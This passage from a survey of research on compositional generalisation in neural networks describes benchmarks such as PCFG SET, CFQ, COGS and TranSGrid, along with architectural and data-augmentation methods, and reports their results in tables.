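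All five tests use PCFG SET, an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. Its ten functions include "repeat", which writes a string twice, "swap", which exchanges its first and last letters, "echo", which doubles its last letter, and "append", which joins two strings. Functions can apply to the results of other functions, to any depth, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. The instructions are as long and as deeply nested as sentences in a large collection of English text. Hupkes and colleagues trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer on about 85,000 of these instructions, with slightly smaller training sets for tests that required leaving something out.

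| Test | Example | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out instructions | Any | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity: a new pair of functions | "Swap repeat", after training with both words but never side by side | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity: more functions than in training | Nine or more, after training on up to eight | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity: a synonym makes no difference | "Repeat_syn" for "repeat", both equally common in training | 80% | 95% | 98% |
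| Substitutivity with a rare synonym | The same, but "repeat_syn" appeared only in one-function instructions | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism: working from the inside out makes no difference | "Reverse echo A B C" in one step or two | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation: applying a rule to an exception | Answering C C B A to "reverse echo A B C", although training gave A B C C | 68% | 79% | 88% |

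The first three rows give accuracy. The rows for substitutivity and localism give the share of cases in which two outputs matched, whether or not they were right. The last row gives the largest share of exceptions to which the network applied the ordinary rule at any point in training. Children who say "goed" for "went" make the same kind of mistake, which suggests that they have learned a rule. But a good learner should eventually get the exceptions right, so a higher number is not always better. The result also depended heavily on how common the exceptions were. With five times as many, the networks hardly overgeneralised. With a tenth as many, the LSTM and the Transformer were still applying the rule to them when training ended.

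The drop from 92 to 72 per cent for the Transformer surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because the ordinary test also requires much recombination. They suggested that the networks had learned some common pairs of functions as single units, which would not help with a pair they had never seen. The localism test supports this. Some networks could carry out "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the answer to both is E E D C B A. No string in the training instructions had more than five letters, and the LSTM's accuracy on single functions fell to zero at six letters, so it had evidently not learned "reverse" as an operation that works on any string.

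The substitutivity scores are high partly because two outputs match whenever both are correct, even if the network has not learned that the words are synonyms. When at least one output was wrong, the Transformer's outputs for the rare synonyms matched only 34 per cent of the time.

Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the networks for these tests and warned against drawing general conclusions about the three designs from the scores. Vegner and colleagues think the systematicity test probably requires only the weakest of Hadley's three levels, since most functions will have appeared in most positions during training. If so, the networks had trouble with the easiest kind of recombination even after training on more than 80,000 examples.

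### Measuring how new a combination is

The score on the systematicity test also depends on which pairs the experimenters leave out. The Transformer got 53 per cent on "swap repeat" but 80 per cent on "repeat remove_second". Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced such choices with a number, the compound divergence, which measures how far the combinations in the test set differ from those in training. If pₖ is the share of combination k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set, then

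compound divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9.

The atom divergence does the same for the individual parts, with both exponents set to 0.5. A good test of recombination has a high compound divergence and an atom divergence close to zero.

These invented splits use pictures of blue and green rectangles and triangles. In both the training and test sets of each split, half of the pictures are blue and half show triangles, so the atom divergence is zero.

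| | Blue rectangle | Blue triangle | Green rectangle | Green triangle | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1, training | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | |
| Split 1, test | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Split 2, training | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | |
| Split 2, test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.46 |
| Split 3, training | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | |
| Split 3, test | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |

For split 3, the sum is

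2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 ≈ 0.12 + 0.72 ≈ 0.85,

so the divergence is about 0.15. Showing just a few blue triangles in training thus takes the divergence most of the way from 1 to 0. With both exponents at 0.5 it would be 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought it mattered more whether a combination occurred in training at all than whether it was equally common in both sets.

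They applied the measure to CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films. The network has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a large database of facts. A simple question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", and a harder one is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The parts, or atoms, are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries, and the combinations, or compounds, are groups of rules that apply together. A program sorted questions into training and test sets to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or below. It reached a compound divergence of about 0.7.

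| | CFQ, random split | CFQ, highest divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, highest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer (reuses one layer many times) | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues also made splits with divergences between these extremes, and accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length for only 11 to 22 per cent. On SCAN the networks' accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent up to a divergence of about 0.2, but on CFQ it did not. According to *-CFQ* (2020), accuracy also falls as divergence rises for networks designed for compositional generalisation. More data of the same kind seemed unlikely to help much, since the gains on CFQ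 flattened out at around 80,000 training examples.

Every network, in every run, gave a wrong answer to "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. A typical answer left out the condition that the director edited M1. The training set had 1,432 questions of the form "Did X edit and direct Y?" and 909 of the form "Did X edit Y and Z?", but none with both uses of "and". A person who understood the two shorter questions would easily understand the longer one.

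Compound divergence still depends on how people define the parts. If a network treats a common pair of functions as one unit, as Hupkes and colleagues suspected, its parts differ from those the experimenters chose, and the measure will misjudge what is new to it. Accuracy on CFQ was closely correlated with compound divergence, which suggests that this was not a large problem there.

### New words and new structures

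A single measure of novelty does not distinguish a familiar word in a new place from a sentence structure that is itself new. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested the two separately. They used a fragment of English whose sentence types make up 70 to 80 per cent of the sentences in ordinary text. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical form, such as

"A cat smiled" → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁).

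This means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling that x₁ performs. Each variable's number is the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero.

COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of test, each with 1,000 sentences. Eighteen kinds are lexical, which means they put a familiar word in a structure it did not appear in during training, and three are structural.

| Kind | In training | In the test |
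|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| Lexical | Paula (on its own) | The child helped Paula |
| Lexical | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed |
| Structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| Structural | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced |
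| Structural | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor |

Training sentences had at most two levels of nesting, while the tests of deeper nesting had between three and twelve.

Kim and Linzen trained LSTMs and Transformers on COGS. The networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary held-out sentences but only 16 to 35 per cent on sentences of 21 new kinds. Scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The structural tests were harder than the lexical ones.

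*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the lexical tests only require a network to fill fixed templates. Lexical tests make up 18 of the 21 kinds, so a network can get a good average without handling new structures. The pretrained Transformer T5 averaged 83 per cent overall, with 97 per cent on the lexical tests, 9 per cent on one structural test and zero on the other two. Vegner and colleagues put all 21 kinds at Hadley's strong level, so his levels do not distinguish lexical from structural tests either.

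The zeros are surprising because the sentences are so simple. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) traced part of the failure in *ReCOGS* to the way COGS writes its logical forms. COGS counts an answer as correct only if every symbol matches, but many of the symbols do not affect the meaning. For example, the network has to write each variable as an "x", an underscore and a number, although the number alone would do.

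When Wu and colleagues removed the "x" and the underscore, a small Transformer's accuracy on sentences like "The child helped Paula" rose from 62 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy on names that had appeared only as subjects and now appeared as objects rose from 74 to 92 per cent. Its average over all the tests rose only from 81 to 84 per cent, and the change did not significantly help with new structures.

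The variable numbers were more of a problem in the structural tests. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is x₁, but in training a noun followed by a phrase like "on the table" was always an object and so always had a higher number. Deeply nested sentences are longer, so their variables can have numbers that never occurred in training. The choice of number is logically irrelevant, since replacing x₁ with x₃₀ throughout a logical form doesn't change its meaning. Wu and colleagues joined training examples together to make longer ones, and rewrote the logical forms without changing their meaning. Even small networks trained from scratch then made progress on new structures.

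ReCOGS, their revised test, gives variables numbers that do not depend on word order. "Mia ate a cake" becomes

Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21),

where the theme is the thing eaten. ReCOGS is not simply an easier version of COGS, because the old numbering had also made some of the tests artificially easy. It remained very difficult for the networks of 2023, so notation was responsible for only part of the original failure.

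A new notation can also make a test too easy. Another group had rewritten COGS without any variables and reported much better scores. But their version represents "A zebra needs to walk" as

need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra)),

which Wu and colleagues read as "a zebra needs a zebra to walk". Nothing in it requires the two zebras to be the same animal. Keeping track of that is one of the harder parts of the task, so some of the improvement came from leaving it out.

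SLOG (2023), a successor to COGS that concentrates on new structures, adopts the changes from ReCOGS and adds 17 more kinds of test. Vegner and colleagues consider it a good test of strong systematicity. They are much more cautious about COGS, because a model's success or failure on it may come from the notation.

### Pictures and grid worlds

CLEVR-CoGenT (2017) is a large-scale version of the blue triangle problem. A network answers questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres. In training, cubes come in four colours and cylinders in four others, and in the test the two shapes swap colours. Spheres appear in every colour throughout, so the network has evidence that colour does not determine shape.

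CLOSURE (2019) keeps the pictures from the CLEVR dataset but pairs them with new questions. These use familiar phrases, such as "the same size as", in combinations that never occur in CLEVR's own questions. A network that recognises every object may therefore still fail because it cannot combine the phrases in the question.

Vegner and colleagues place CLEVR at Hadley's weak level, partly because its objects are indivisible and its concepts do not always appear in new contexts. They also doubt that Hadley's levels apply to vision at all. A noun can move from subject to object, but pictures have no agreed grammar that would define the equivalent change for a colour. One possibility is that a colour that has always filled a shape now appears only in its outline, but the usual picture datasets do not test this.

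In gSCAN (2020), the network has to carry out commands in a grid of coloured shapes. The right actions for "walk to the small circle" depend on where the circle is and which other circles are there, since the same circle can be the small one in one grid and the big one in another. In SCAN, by contrast, "jump twice" always has the same translation. Qi and colleagues object that gSCAN mostly tests whether a network can find the right object. Once it has, the route usually follows directly from the grid.

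These tests do not seem to measure a single ability. Vegner and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which the same methods ranked differently across several datasets, all meant to test compositional generalisation.

### Scoring the rule instead of the answers

All of these tests depend on knowing what the network was trained on. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a language model's pretraining text may contain the held-out combinations. They also object that a correct answer does not show whether the model understood how the parts combine.

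In their alternative test, the model sees every example and has to write a program that reproduces them all. Each example pairs a string of four letters with a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, so there are 16 strings, and each letter determines four cells of the grid. The score falls as the program lists more entries. A program with one rule for each of the eight possible letters needs 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 entries and scores 100. A program that lists every string with its grid needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries and scores zero. Wrong outputs also lower the score.

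o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when each controlled a column and less than 1 when the four cells were in random places. In the random condition its programs almost never gave a wrong grid, but they used 318 entries on average. The model had written out a lookup table. A test that looked only at the outputs would have given it nearly full marks. However, the model might have been able to find the rule and simply preferred the list, which is a perfectly sensible way to store 16 items.

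### Parts that interact

In September 2026, Qi and colleagues criticised earlier tests for leaving out much of what makes recombination difficult. In SCAN and PCFG SET, the parts hardly affect one another, so the effect of the whole follows easily from the effects of the parts. Many tests also rely on longer inputs or outputs to show that a model generalises. In SCAN, PCFG SET and COGS, the input specifies what to combine and in what order, so the model never has to find a suitable combination.

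In their own test, TranSGrid, the network receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns one into the other. Of the ten kinds of move, some shift the digits along a row or column, some exchange neighbouring rows or columns, and some rotate a 2 × 2 block. A program carries out the network's moves and checks the resulting board, so any series that works counts as correct.

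Moves that overlap can partly undo each other. The table follows two rows of three digits from a larger board.

| Move | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 |
| Rotate the left block clockwise | 4 1 3 | 5 2 6 |
| Rotate the right block clockwise | 4 2 1 | 5 6 3 |
| Rotate the left block anticlockwise | 2 6 1 | 4 5 3 |

At the end, 4 and 5 are back where they began and the other four digits have changed places. Someone who saw only the first and last boards would struggle to guess that there had been three rotations. Qi and colleagues chose twelve such patterns, each three to five moves long, and used up to three of them in each TranSGrid problem.

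They trained seven Transformers on 30 million problems with solutions of one to nine moves. They then tested the networks on 4,800 held-out problems, generated in the same way as the training data, and 4,800 TranSGrid problems. The problems in both sets had solutions of one to twelve moves. These are the results for the largest network with one attempt at each problem.

| Problems | Solved |
|---|---|
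| Ordinary held-out problems | 79.6% |
| TranSGrid, all | 55.3% |
| TranSGrid, 1 to 4 moves | 95.9% |
| TranSGrid, 5 to 8 moves | 54.3% |
| TranSGrid, 9 to 12 moves | 15.8% |

The 15.8 per cent for the hardest third partly reflects solution length, since the training data had no solutions of ten moves or more. The 54.3 per cent for the middle third is better evidence, because training included solutions of all those lengths. The larger networks did much better on ordinary problems of similar length. However, this gap could arise simply because the ordinary problems were designed to resemble the training data, while the patterns in TranSGrid may have been rare in it.

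Qi and colleagues then made two easier versions of the test to find out where the difficulty came from. In one, the solutions were as long as before, up to nine steps, but the moves affected separate parts of the board and so could not interfere with each other. The largest network solved 78.4 per cent, almost as many as in the ordinary set. This is good evidence that interaction between the moves causes most of the gap.

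In the other version, the network received every move of a solution except the last. Qi and colleagues report that this also brought performance back to roughly the ordinary level, but for the largest network that is true only with eight attempts at each problem. It then solved 78.4 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent of ordinary problems. With one attempt, it solved 65.3 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent of ordinary problems. Because it failed about a third of the time when it had only one move to supply, it probably has trouble keeping track of the board as well as working out a plan.

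Qi and colleagues trained all seven networks from scratch. The largest had 88 million weights, far fewer than current language models have. Each increase in size raised the TranSGrid score, from 16.1 per cent for the smallest network to 55.3 per cent for the largest, so a much larger model might well do better.

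## Methods that build structure into the network, 2016 to 2022

Most of the networks that failed these tests had general-purpose designs. Nothing in them kept a picture's colours apart from its shapes, or the word "jump" apart from the word "twice". From about 2016, many researchers tried to build in this separation by giving the network a different part for each factor, so that a new combination would use only parts that were already trained.

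*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains in terms of probabilities why this should work. Take the training set of blue rectangles and green triangles, in which half of the pictures are blue and half show triangles. A model that learns how common each whole combination is will give the blue triangle a probability of 0. A model that learns about colour and shape separately will give it

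P(blue) × P(triangle) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The separate model fits the training set less well because it assigns probability to blue triangles, which never appear there. Training therefore does not favour this model, so the designer has to build in a preference for it.

### Neural module networks

Jacob Andreas and colleagues proposed a way to answer questions about pictures in *Neural Module Networks* (2015). Their system assembles a new network for each question from a stock of small networks called modules. *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) lists five kinds. For example, attention[dog] highlights the part of the picture that contains a dog, re-attention[above] moves the highlight upwards, and classification[colour] names the colour of the highlighted part. For "What colour is the thing above the dog?", one could connect them like this:

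attention[dog] → re-attention[above] → classification[colour].

The system uses each module for many questions, and backpropagation trains the modules together. If training on other questions has taught attention[cat] to find cats, the system can also name the colour of the thing above the cat.

The difficulty is choosing the layout, meaning which modules to use and how to connect them. In *Visual Question Answering* (2016), Andreas's team used hand-written rules to turn a parser's output into a layout. The rules discarded some of the grammar, so "What is standing on the field?" became what(stand). *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that the parser failed on many questions from the CLEVR dataset, and that the resulting networks then did not reflect the question's structure at all. That paper and *Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the rules with a network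 that predicts the layout. But the predictor first had to be trained on several thousand correct layouts, as Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues note in *Systematic Generalization* (2018).

Bahdanau's team built the SQOOP dataset to test how much the layout matters. Each picture contains five scattered letters and digits, and each question has the form "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character. Training therefore covers 36 × 4 = 144 questions, with about 7,000 pictures for each, and the test covers the other 4,896. If the pairs are chosen at random, about a third of the characters never come second in training, so the test questions that put them second reach Hadley's strong level.

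Each module network had three modules, one for each character and one for the relation. In the tree layout, the two character modules processed the picture separately, and the relation module combined their results. In the chain layout, the picture passed through all three modules in turn.

The tree made almost no mistakes on the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. MAC and FiLM, two general-purpose networks for answering questions about pictures, got 14 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong. The tree probably did better than the chain because its relation module receives two locations and does not depend on which characters are there. In the chain, the module for one character works on the output of the module for the other, so it can learn behaviour that works only for the pairs in training.

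MAC was nearly perfect in 3 of 15 runs. In those runs, one of its units focused on the first character's name and another on the second's. A general-purpose network can therefore learn this separation on its own, but not reliably.

Bahdanau and colleagues then had the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. The table gives the results on the hardest version for two module designs, Residual and Find.

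| Probability of the tree at the start | Residual, at the end | Residual, errors | Find, at the end | Find, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When the tree layout started with a low probability, training never arrived at it. Even a starting probability of 0.1 is higher than a more realistic task would give, because such a task would have far more than two possible layouts.

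In another experiment, Bahdanau's team fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use. The network got 27 per cent of the answers wrong when each character had one partner in training. With two partners, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect. The team concluded that replacing hand-set parts with learnable ones may not be enough, and that training may have to favour systematic solutions explicitly. The result with two partners suggests that slightly more varied training data can sometimes have the same effect.

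### Neuro-symbolic systems

Neuro-symbolic systems leave part of the computation to an ordinary program. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and Kohli, 2019) described a system that finds the objects in a picture, represents each as a vector and translates a question about the picture into a program. For "How many blue triangles are there?", the program would select the blue objects, select the triangles among them and count the result. To select the blue objects, the system compares each object's vector with a vector it has learned for "blue". Programmers supply the steps a program can use, such as selecting and counting.

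The system learns from pictures with questions and answers, starting with easy ones. Nobody has to label the objects or write the programs. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) reports that after training on simple questions about a few objects, the system could handle more complex questions and scenes. All the systems it was compared with did much worse on the complex ones.

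*Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to SCAN. Its neural network operates a simple machine instead of producing the actions itself. The machine has a stack, which holds unfinished work, and a separate memory. The network chooses among seven operations, including reading a word, translating the top of the stack into actions, and joining sequences together. The main steps for "jump around right" are as follows:

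| Step | Top of the stack | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Read "jump" and translate it | JUMP | |
| Read "around" | JUMP, around | |
| Read "right", translate it and store it | JUMP, around | RTURN |
| Join the turn and the jump | around | RTURN JUMP |
| Join four copies of the result | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP | |

At each step, the network takes as input the next word, the top two levels of the stack and the memory, so it can process a long command through the same small decisions as a short one. The system scored 100 per cent on the "jump", "around right" and length splits in all five runs. An LSTM with a trainable stack but no such machine scored 17 per cent on the length split and almost nothing on the other two.

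The system also sorts words into categories. If two commands need the same series of operations, it puts the words in matching positions into the same category, so "twice" and "thrice" share one. Success on the length split depends on these categories, because the training set includes "around right twice" but never "around right thrice". Without them, three of the five runs scored only about 20 per cent. The network could then wrongly apply "thrice" to "right" alone in "jump around right thrice", which gives (3 + 1) × 4 = 16 actions instead of 2 × 4 × 3 = 24.

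During training, the network could read a whole command and translate it in one go, as an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network does. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues arranged the commands into six lessons, from short to long, and searched for a correct series of operations for each command. The search favoured solutions in which no single translation produced more than two actions.

### Separating words from their order

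Some designs keep two kinds of information apart without a symbolic machine. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, took the idea from evidence that the brain has partly separate systems for grammar and meaning. One stream of their network turns each word into a vector that contains nothing about the other words. The other stream reads the command with an LSTM and decides how much attention each word should get for each action. The network then chooses action i from

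dᵢ = αᵢ₁m₁ + αᵢ₂m₂ + … + αᵢₙmₙ,

where mⱼ is the vector for word j and αᵢⱼ is the attention it gets.

For "jump twice", the network has to attend to "jump" for both actions. It can learn this pattern from "walk twice", and it can learn from the one-word command that "jump" means JUMP. Over 25 runs on the "jump" split, the median accuracy was 91.0 per cent, but the mean was 78.4 per cent because some runs had low accuracy. Accuracy fell when Russin and colleagues let information about word order into the stream for meanings, which supports their explanation.

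Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, used a very similar design but added noise to both streams during training, to stop either from carrying more information than it needed. Let X₁ be the actions that a command mentions and X₂ the way it arranges them, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the same two things in the output. If Y₁ depends only on X₁, and Y₂ only on X₂, then

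P(Y₁, Y₂ | X₁, X₂) = P(Y₁ | X₁) × P(Y₂ | X₂).

If a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right actions and 0.99 to the right arrangement, it assigns a probability of about 0.98 to the correct output, even if that combination never occurred in training. The network scored 98.8 per cent on "jump".

In SCAN, a word usually either names an action or determines how actions are arranged. Li and colleagues also made a task in which the same word both names something and affects the order of the output. The network has to put adjectives into a fixed order, so "push blue metal small cube" becomes PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL. In training, the word "rubber" appeared with only one set of other words. Their network got every test command right, while an LSTM got 2 per cent right.

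Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, built in a symmetry between words. Let g be the operation that exchanges "jump" with "walk" in a command and JUMP with WALK in a series of actions. A network f is equivariant to g if

f(g(command)) = g(f(command)).

The design makes this true whatever the network's weights, so once the network learns to carry out "walk twice", it can also carry out "jump twice". But Furrer and colleagues point out that someone has to tell the network which words and actions correspond.

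Such an exchange also applies to the whole command at once, so it turns "walk twice and walk" into "jump twice and jump", but never into "jump twice and walk". *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes a network that can generalise from one command to exponentially many new ones, whereas earlier equivariant networks could generalise to only a fixed number.

These are the accuracies on SCAN. The figure for Russin's network on "jump" is the median.

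| Design | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.1% | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Russin and colleagues | 91.0% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 83.2% | 20.3% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing one word with another does not change the arrangement of the actions, so a network can reuse an arrangement it has already learned. A longer command may need a new arrangement, and only the stack machine could build one reliably.

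### Disentangled representations

In a disentangled representation, each factor, such as colour or shape, has its own component. Researchers hoped that networks, mostly variational autoencoders, could learn such representations from unlabelled pictures. In these networks, an encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a decoder redraws the picture from them. Training includes a penalty that researchers can strengthen to encourage each number to represent a single factor.

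*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disentanglement helps with new combinations. One of its datasets contains pictures of simple objects that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers divided each of these five factors into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and left one combination out of training. All the autoencoders could redraw the missing pictures. But they all failed when the researchers left out every square in the right half of the picture, although the training data included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

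Success did not depend on how disentangled the representations were. The less disentangled autoencoders tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that place. Montero and colleagues concluded that the autoencoders had probably passed the easier test by relying on similar training pictures.

They also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true value of every factor. Even with this perfectly disentangled representation, the decoder could not draw the missing squares. That makes sense, because an ordinary decoder can mix the factors in its first layer, and nothing forces it to draw a square the same way on both sides of the picture. The tree in SQOOP avoided this problem because it also kept the processing of the two characters separate.

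Because redrawing a picture might give a network too little reason to combine factors, Montero's team also had the network change one property of a picture to match a second picture. Its representations became highly disentangled, but it failed in the same way. A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), found that the encoder also contributed to the failure. It gave unseen combinations, such as a square on the right, numbers close to those of familiar ones, as if the square were some other shape.

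*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies in which disentanglement had no relation to recombination, or even a negative one. It criticises both studies for using a single number for each factor and looking only at variational autoencoders. The evidence is therefore strong against that method but weaker against disentanglement in general.

### Independent causal mechanisms

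Another line of work starts from the process that generated the data. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, this process consists of separate modules that do not influence one another. For example, whatever gives an object its colour does not affect its shape. Li argues that a model with the same modules should generalise systematically.

Ordinary probability has nothing to say about the blue triangle if the training distribution never produces one. The probability of a label given a blue triangle would be

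P(label, blue, triangle) / P(blue, triangle) = 0/0,

which is undefined. In causal theory, one can instead intervene, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and leaving the other mechanisms alone. Suppose somebody takes a green triangle and paints it blue. The mechanism that connects the shape with the word "triangle" works as before, and the mechanism for colour already connects blue with "blue". The answer is then "blue triangle", by the same multiplication that Li and colleagues used for SCAN.

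All of this depends on the mechanisms being independent. The training pictures cannot confirm that they are, because the rule "say rectangle whenever there is blue" fits the pictures just as well. Li adds that research on causal learning is at an early stage and mostly assumes the factors in the input are already separate.

Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, designed by Anirudh Goyal and colleagues, divides a recurrent network into several small ones that work mostly on their own and exchange information through attention. Attention can help with new combinations because each part receives only a little of the input, such as a single word, which is more likely to be familiar than the whole sentence. But Li doubts that attention alone will produce independent mechanisms, because they require some connections to be permanently absent, whereas attention selects connections anew for each input.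 He also cites work from 2022 which found that modular networks trained as a whole use their modules poorly, because the modules do not specialise as they should.

### Were the designs fitted to the tests?

The main objection to these methods is that their designers knew what the test would require. SCAN's "jump" split requires a network to replace one verb with another, and several of the designs do little else. Furrer and colleagues took Li and colleagues' network, which had scored 98.8 per cent on "jump", and tested it on the CFQ questions with the highest compound divergence. It scored 7.1 per cent, less than half as much as an LSTM with attention or a Transformer. Furrer and colleagues also had to add words to each question, because the design assumes that every output symbol comes from an input word.

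The stack machine has the same weakness. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports that the stack machine scored 100 per cent on SCAN but about zero on PCFG SET, the string-editing language. Its operations for copying and joining sequences are almost exactly what SCAN requires.

Defenders of these methods have some good replies. Chen and colleagues point out that they did not specify SCAN's rules, or even their number, and that the same machine also succeeded at parsing and a small translation task. The recursive machine of 2022 scored 100 per cent on both SCAN and PCFG SET, so a neuro-symbolic design can work on both. Pretraining, the main alternative, helps with "jump", but Furrer and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the length split by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

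*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) concedes that module networks are not directly comparable with other networks, because the module networks received the best layout in advance. It argues that their better generalisation still shows what they could offer when a suitable layout can be found for each question. This is fair, but attempts to find the layout often failed in SQOOP. The experiments provide good evidence that the right structure is enough for systematic generalisation on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that networks can learn that structure themselves.

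### Work since 2022

Researchers have continued to develop several of these ideas. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) extends word symmetries in pretrained language models to larger sets of word exchanges. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests networks that represent each object in a picture separately. These networks could draw familiar shapes in new colours, which Montero's autoencoders could not, but still had trouble with familiar shapes at new rotations.

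The problem that Montero's team found is still open. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) returns to it, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) says that the relationship between disentanglement and recombination remains unclear. The 2026 paper builds Smolensky's roles and fillers into attention. If a picture contains a yellow triangle, the network can search for an object whose colour is yellow and then retrieve whatever fills that object's shape role. Neuro-symbolic research has moved towards agents, as in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*. A language model that calls programs now divides the work between a network and the programs it calls, much as neuro-symbolic systems do.

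## Methods that change the data or the training, 2016 to 2022

If a network fails on "jump twice", one can add "jump twice" to its training data instead of redesigning the network. Adding it by hand would just give the network the answer, but a program can sometimes work out the new example from others already in the training set.

### Recombining the training examples

Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, trained recurrent networks to translate questions into database queries. One of their datasets, GeoQuery, has 600 training questions about US geography, including "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?" The state's name appears in both the question and the query, so a program can replace it in both with another state's name, producing "what states border ohio?" and the correct query. The method assumes that the rest of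 the question means the same whichever state it names.

Other rules filled the gap with a whole phrase or joined two unrelated questions. The best mixtures of rules raised accuracy from 85.0 to 89.3 per cent on GeoQuery and from 76.3 to 83.3 per cent on questions about flights. Joining questions teaches a network nothing about how their parts combine, but it makes the examples harder. In a separate experiment with an artificial language, adding longer examples helped more than adding short ones, even though all the test examples were short.

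Jia and Liang's program required a specification of which words were state names. Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, replaced this with a general rule. If two fragments occur in the same context somewhere in the training data, either can replace the other anywhere. The fragments may have gaps, so "she picks the wug up" and "she puts the wug down" make "picks … up" and "puts … down" interchangeable. In SCAN, a fragment includes both the words and their actions. The table shows two applications of the rule, the second of which gives a wrong result.

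| | Correct result | False result |
|---|---|---|
| Two fragments that can each be a whole command | walk → WALK; jump → JUMP | look → LOOK; walk and run → WALK RUN |
| Another command with the first fragment | walk twice → WALK WALK | look twice → LOOK LOOK |
| New example | jump twice → JUMP JUMP | walk and run twice → WALK RUN WALK RUN |

In SCAN, "twice" applies only to "run" in the last command, so the correct output is WALK RUN RUN. Andreas used fragments of at most four tokens, which limits such errors.

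For the "jump" split, the program added 395 examples to 12,620 existing ones. An LSTM's accuracy rose from 0 to 87 per cent on "jump" and from 0 to 82 per cent on "around right". The added examples included only 5 per cent of the test commands for "jump" and 1 per cent of those for "around right", so the network did most of the generalising itself. But the result for "jump" depends on three training examples in which "walk", "run" and "look" each appear alone as commands. Without them, the program would have had no basis for treating "jump" as a verb.

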